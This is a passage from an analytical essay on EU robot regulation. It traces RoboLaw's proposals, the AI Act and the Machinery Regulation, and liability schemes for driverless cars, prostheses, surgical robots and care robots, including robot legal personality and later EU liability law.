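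When selling a robot, the manufacturer may not know how it will be used. Leenes and colleagues expected future robots to run third-party applications, as smartphones do. Lawmakers could require whoever adds a new use to show that it is safe, but a robot with twenty uses might then need twenty assessments. For such robots, common rules for the body and basic controls, with extra rules for the riskiest uses, seem more practical than a purely case-by-case approach. RoboLaw's preference for a mixture of general and specific measures allows this, though the Guidelines give no example of it in their four classes.

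### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU has since passed two general laws that affect robots, neither specific to them. The AI Act, published in July 2024, classifies AI systems by risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act prohibits some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on others and leaves the rest unregulated. A system may be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers.

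These categories preserve an important part of RoboLaw's argument, since a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a room is not high-risk merely because nobody supervises it. But once a system is classed as high-risk, its particular use matters less. All high-risk systems face the same general requirements, on matters such as data quality and human oversight, and most of the adaptation to particular uses has to come from technical standards. The Act also applies only to AI, so a surgical robot that just reproduces the surgeon's movements may fall outside it, even if the surgeon is badly trained.

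Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the machinery directive that RoboLaw found too broad. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* explains that manufacturers must assess risks over a machine's whole life, taking into account its level of autonomy and any intended changes in its behaviour. This improves on the old directive, but the regulation still covers machines with very different uses.

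At first, a manufacturer of machinery with an AI safety component faced obligations under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. EU legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* quotes the official description of this as a "sectoral approach".

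IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, notes that the EU corrected the starting date of the Machinery Regulation from 14 to 20 January.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

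The new approach's resemblance to RoboLaw's is mostly superficial. Machinery is a sector rather than a class of application, and it includes factory arms and warehouse vehicles as well as many robots that work among the public. Medical devices are treated differently. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Commission may limit AI Act duties where the law on a product such as a medical device or a toy already contains similar ones. This distinguishes a surgical robot from a forklift but not from other medical devices, and RoboLaw criticised the 1993 directive for the same reason.

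Whether workers have lost protection depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record the driver could use to find out why. They object that the Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that legislators meant to reorganise the duties, not abolish them. It adds that manufacturers may meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act.

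Few of those standards exist. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. It supports RoboLaw's claim that a general law is of limited use until somebody works out the details for particular products. It also counts against the project's hope that expert bodies would supply those details quickly, since Bertolini and Palmerini had wanted to rely on these same European bodies.

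## Using fundamental rights to choose a rule: liability for four devices

RoboLaw's lawyers used the fundamental rights recognised in EU law to judge whether a rule's incentives are desirable. All four devices they studied raise the question of who pays when a robot causes harm, and the lawyers' answers show how they applied this standard.

### Rights as limits and as reasons

The Treaty of Lisbon made the EU Charter legally binding, with the same force as the EU's founding treaties. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it affects robot manufacturers mostly through legislation. For the project, Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013) went through the Charter right by right in *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*. The table lists the provisions RoboLaw mainly relied on, with examples adapted from their study.

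| Charter provision | What it could mean for robots |
|---|---|
| Dignity (Title I) | Leaving an elderly person to machines, with a short human visit every two weeks, might violate it |
| Privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8) | Limits on what a household robot may record |
| Non-discrimination (Article 21) | An employer should not reject an applicant for having a bionic arm |
| Rights of the elderly (Article 25) | A claim to robots that help people live independently |
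| Integration of people with disabilities (Article 26) | A similar claim to prostheses and exoskeletons |
| Health care (Article 35) | Possibly a duty on the EU to stimulate medical robotics |
| Consumer protection (Article 38) | Product liability if a robot does something its buyer was not told about |

The project used these rights in two ways, which Bertolini and Palmerini describe in the volume by Heusel and colleagues. First, it used them to limit what robots may do. Engineers should build safeguards into the machine, and a legislator could ban the machine if the safeguards fail.

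The second use of fundamental rights is to justify favouring particular robots. If a robot helps people to enjoy a right, the law should make it more attractive to develop. This use is more ambitious because a right to health care normally means that the state must provide something for patients, and it takes a further argument to conclude that the state should protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Leenes and colleagues accepted that governments would be choosing which technologies to favour.

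### Separating safety from compensation

In 2014 the main EU law on harm caused by products was the Product Liability Directive of 1985. It made producers strictly liable for defective products, but victims still had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Bertolini and Palmerini argued that this arrangement worked badly for both victims and producers. Proving that a design is defective takes complicated litigation, which uses up money that could have gone to the victim and discourages some victims from suing. Producers face costs they cannot estimate in advance, and may decide not to develop a useful product. The project called this a technology-chilling effect.

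RoboLaw proposed separating safety from compensation instead of using one rule for both. Safety would depend on binding technical standards for each class of robot, and compensation would be handled separately. RoboLaw considered capping the producer's liability, but victims would still have to win in court, and a cap can easily be too high to reassure producers or too low to compensate victims. It also considered exempting the producer altogether, in which case somebody else has to pay. A no-fault fund can do this. Victims only need to show that the accident is of a kind the fund covers, and they receive money quickly, though usually less than a court would award. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme of this type, and Sweden and France also have some.

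The usual objection to no-fault schemes is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Bertolini and Palmerini thought that safety standards, administrative fines and criminal law could partly address this. Their answer therefore depends largely on the standards, but neither the international nor the European standards bodies had written any for robotic prostheses.

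### Driverless cars

Bertolini and Palmerini expected strict liability to cause little trouble once driverless cars worked reliably without supervision. They worried about the years before that, when producers would face large and uncertain claims and courts would have to divide the blame between the producer and a driver who was still supervising.

RoboLaw proposed two schemes for driverless cars. In the first, the owner must buy third-party insurance, and the insurer pays anyone the car injures. If the insurer could then recover the money from the producer, the producer would be nearly as exposed as before, so RoboLaw suggested exempting producers whose vehicles had met the technical standards and been certified. In the second, victims claim from their own insurer or from a special fund, and only have to prove that a driverless car was involved. Producers and users could share the cost,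 and users would again have no claim against the producer.

Tilburg's study of automated cars, as summarised in CORDIS, also recommended seriously considering first-party insurance, which Sweden already used. The insurance was meant to reduce the chilling effect without weakening the incentive that product liability gives manufacturers to build safe cars. The two proposals differ more than they seem to, because an exemption removes that incentive and relies on certification to replace it.

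Bertolini later had doubts about making owners pay. *On Robots and Insurance* (2016), which he wrote with Salvini, Morachioli, Trieste and others, argues that once nobody in the car can intervene, only the producer or designer is responsible for how it drives. Compulsory insurance for the owner would then be "completely unjustified" on ordinary principles of fault. The paper suggests that existing insurance might be adequate until cars reach that stage.

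### Prosthetic limbs

A robotic hand goes wherever its wearer goes, so the harm from a failure can range from a broken glass to several deaths if the wearer is driving. Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms, was allowed to drive a specially adapted car with his two prostheses, one of them controlled by signals from his nerves. He died after a road accident. Bertolini and Palmerini do not claim that a prosthesis caused the accident, but use the case to show what a court would have to find out if someone made that claim.

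For prostheses, RoboLaw recommended a no-fault fund. It would cover all accidents except those that someone caused deliberately or that had nothing to do with the prosthesis. Producers would pay into the fund through a tax or a percentage of the sale price, and the state might contribute as a form of welfare for disabled people. In return, wearers could not sue the producer of a certified device.

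RoboLaw preferred a public or subsidised fund to private insurance because prostheses have so few users. Suppose claims in one year come to €2 million. Dividing that among 1,000 prostheses would cost €2,000 per device, compared with €2 per car if it were divided among a million cars.

A million cars would cause more accidents than a thousand prostheses, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in average cost. The difference in predictability would remain even if the risk per device were the same. If each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a €2 million claim, again purely for illustration, the average annual cost would be €2,000 per device in both markets. The insurer of the cars could expect about 1,000 claims a year and would rarely be wrong by more than 6 or 7 per cent. The insurer of the prostheses could expect one claim a year, but would see none in roughly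 37 years out of 100 and two or more in about 26. A private insurer would want a large margin for that uncertainty, or would refuse to insure the prostheses.

Missing data makes this worse. Morachioli and colleagues note that insurers set premiums from the frequency and severity of past accidents, and that for prostheses only everyday use will produce those figures. Sant'Anna had already had the same problem with DustCart, its rubbish-collecting robot. The university bought extra cover for the trial in Peccioli, but the insurer had no accident data to base the price on. The authors considered insurance priced this way acceptable for one supervised test but useless for selling a product to the public.

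The legal argument for the fund comes from Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU ratified in December 2010. Governments that join the convention undertake to promote research into assistive technologies and to promote their availability, "giving priority to technologies at an affordable cost". Bertolini and Palmerini thought one could read this as requiring a favourable legal framework for prostheses, possibly including different liability rules.

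That reading goes well beyond the text of Article 4, which does not mention liability. A government could comply by funding research or helping people to buy prostheses. Affordability might even be a reason against the scheme if manufacturers added the contribution to the price. It is easier to accept the authors' more modest conclusion that, because of the convention, treating prostheses more favourably than other products would not be arbitrary.

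### Surgical robots

For surgery, Bertolini and Palmerini kept the surgeon's liability separate from the producer's. Surgeons would be liable for negligence under a single EU-wide standard, because a surgeon may one day operate on a patient in another country. A judge could then consider everything that affected the surgeon's performance.

RoboLaw was more concerned about the producer's position. A strict liability claim against the producer is easier for a patient than a negligence claim against a doctor, so patients might blame the robot for surgeons' errors. Only a few companies in the world made surgical robots, and the threat of such claims could keep competitors out.

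RoboLaw proposed limiting the patient's right to sue the producer of a surgical robot. The patient could still sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine, since the hospital chose to use it. If the robot had malfunctioned, the hospital could recover its costs from the producer. This proposal is milder than the exemption for cars, because the producer still pays for defects. The hospital, which is better placed than a patient to judge, would decide whether a case against the producer was worth bringing. It would also bear the cost if it could not prove the defect, which might make some hospitals reluctant to buy a robot.

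Proof was already difficult. The da Vinci system can record every command it receives during an operation, but hospitals and patients normally had no direct access to the recording. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted patients to have a legal right to the data on request, which would be useful under almost any liability rule.

### Care robots and legal personality

Care robots pose partly the opposite problem, because the producer might escape liability and leave the victim without compensation. A care robot may behave in ways nobody could have foreseen, and the 1985 directive gave producers a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow them to discover the defect. Bertolini and Palmerini suggested fitting care robots with black boxes that record their sensor readings and decisions.

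RoboLaw also suggested that in some cases the law might treat the robot as a legal person, as it treats a corporation. Someone would provide the robot with capital, and the robot could earn fees, make authorised purchases and pay for the damage it caused. Part of its earnings could go to the owner as a dividend. RoboLaw proposed this as a convenient way to set money aside and limit the risk to the people behind the machine, not as recognition of the robot as an autonomous being.

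Limiting their risk can leave victims without full compensation. If, for example, a robot has €20,000 and causes €100,000 of harm, the victim loses €80,000 unless insurance covers the rest. But if the robot has enough insurance, there is little reason to make it a legal person. Bertolini and Palmerini conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results. They made no firm recommendation for care robots because the possible uses were too varied. But they thought it undesirable to leave most of the cost to users who buy their own insurance, since some would be elderly or disabled, and they mentioned no-fault schemes as one alternative.

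Koops and colleagues considered legal status mainly for softbots, which might soon perform important economic tasks fairly independently. They thought that limited legal status could become a reason to grant softbots some fundamental rights, such as privacy. The corporate model was supposed to avoid leading to such rights, although companies can also claim some, including the right to a fair trial.

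The European Parliament took up several of these ideas in its 2017 resolution. According to SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, the Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, a supplementary fund for victims, limited liability for those covered by the fund and, in the long run, a specific legal status for robots. But in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

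### When rights conflict

The four proposals depend on being able to tell which rule a right supports. This is difficult when a device serves one right and threatens another. Koops and colleagues describe how a care robot can help an elderly woman bathe or use the toilet without her husband having to see her. She gains independence and privacy. But the robot needs cameras and sensors, and somebody may be able to watch the recordings. The robot could also stop her from climbing on a chair, which would protect her health but restrict her freedom.

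Design can settle some of these conflicts. The robot could analyse her movements without transmitting pictures, or wait to be invited into a room. Koops and colleagues did not expect it to settle all of them, and they did not want developers to decide by default which values matter most. Constitutions generally do not rank rights, and courts usually weigh them in each dispute instead. Koops and colleagues thought this left too much uncertainty.

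They instead proposed soft law, in the form of shared guidelines for different kinds of care robot and different settings, which judges could consult but would not have to follow. Guidelines could well establish that a robot should knock before entering. They are less convincing where the parties disagree about what matters more, because the people who write them have to choose a side without a democratic mandate. Palmerini's own criticism a year later, that soft law tends either to stay vague or to deal only with technical safety, applies here too.

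The liability proposals contain the same kind of conflict. Exempting the producer of a prosthesis from liability may bring more prostheses to market, which serves Article 26. But it also removes the wearer's claim under product liability law, which Koops and colleagues connected with Article 38. Both rights belong to the wearer. A no-fault fund makes the exemption fairer, but may pay the wearer less than a court would have awarded.

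Koops and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for industrial robots. They argued that workers' right to safe conditions, in Article 31, rules out even a limited immunity for manufacturers or employers, however much it might encourage innovation. They accepted that ordinary workers' compensation could have a similar effect, because it lets employers avoid lawsuits if they follow safety rules while still paying injured workers something. On this reasoning, rights rule out an exemption that leaves victims unpaid, but don't determine whether an insurer, a fund or the producer should pay.

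### Evidence for a technology-chilling effect

The exemptions are worth considering only if liability discourages useful robots. In CORDIS's cautious summary, Tilburg concluded that a chilling effect was "a distinct possibility" for automated cars. RoboLaw had no figures on robots abandoned for fear of lawsuits.

Its main evidence came from small aircraft in the United States. According to Leenes and colleagues, lawsuits had nearly destroyed the industry before Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994. They cite a 2012 study by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, which found that accidents decreased afterwards because the planes' users invested more in safety. Bertolini and Palmerini had used the same episode to argue that exempting producers from liability does not necessarily make products more dangerous.

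The act is a poor match for what RoboLaw proposed. RoboLaw called it an exemption for commercial aircraft, but it covers small planes outside scheduled passenger service, and it mainly bars claims against the manufacturer once a plane is 18 years old. Manufacturers remained liable for newer planes, so they still had a strong reason to design them well. Under the proposal, a producer of certified prostheses would be free of claims from the first day.

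Accidents fell because pilots and owners could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer and so took more care. RoboLaw's schemes would remove that motive by guaranteeing compensation from a fund or an insurer. A pedestrian also has much less control over a driverless car's safety than a pilot has over an old aeroplane's.

European experience gives the theory little support. Leenes and colleagues note that few people in many member states had sued under the 1985 directive, and they take this as a sign that product liability did little to make products safe. The lack of lawsuits equally suggests that European producers had little to fear from the directive. Leenes and colleagues also report that in October 2015 the head of Volvo's car division promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and that other manufacturers followed. In the United States,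 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 without any general exemption from product liability. But large companies can bear such risks, so their example is weak evidence of how liability would affect a small firm making prosthetic hands.

Morachioli and colleagues attribute the problem to insurance as much as to the liability rules. Without data, insurers may refuse to cover a robot, offer an unsuitable contract or charge too much, and any of these could delay the robot. A new law requiring insurance could make the delay worse. They recommend more testing in realistic surroundings, which would help small producers whether or not the law changed.

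### Liability law since 2014

The EU has since strengthened the victim's claim against the producer. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, so a softbot can be a defective product. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

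These rules address the difficulties of proof that RoboLaw identified, but they are part of product liability law and apply to products in general. A certificate does not exempt the producer from liability. The directive prevents member states from excluding or limiting the producer's liability to the victim, so no country could introduce RoboLaw's exemption for certified cars or prostheses on its own. A country could still create a fund that pays victims alongside the directive.

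A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The Commission put it forward in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. The directive would have given them access to evidence and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still largely governs negligence claims.

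Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 comes closest to RoboLaw's first scheme for cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who can be the person in the driver's seat. The Act provides this quick payment without the exemption, so the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Bertolini and Palmerini thought such claims would preserve the chilling effect.

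In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. He still wanted victims to be paid without having to work out who was at fault. But in 2014 he had looked for a separate solution for each class of robot, while the 2025 proposal applies one rule to all high-risk systems.
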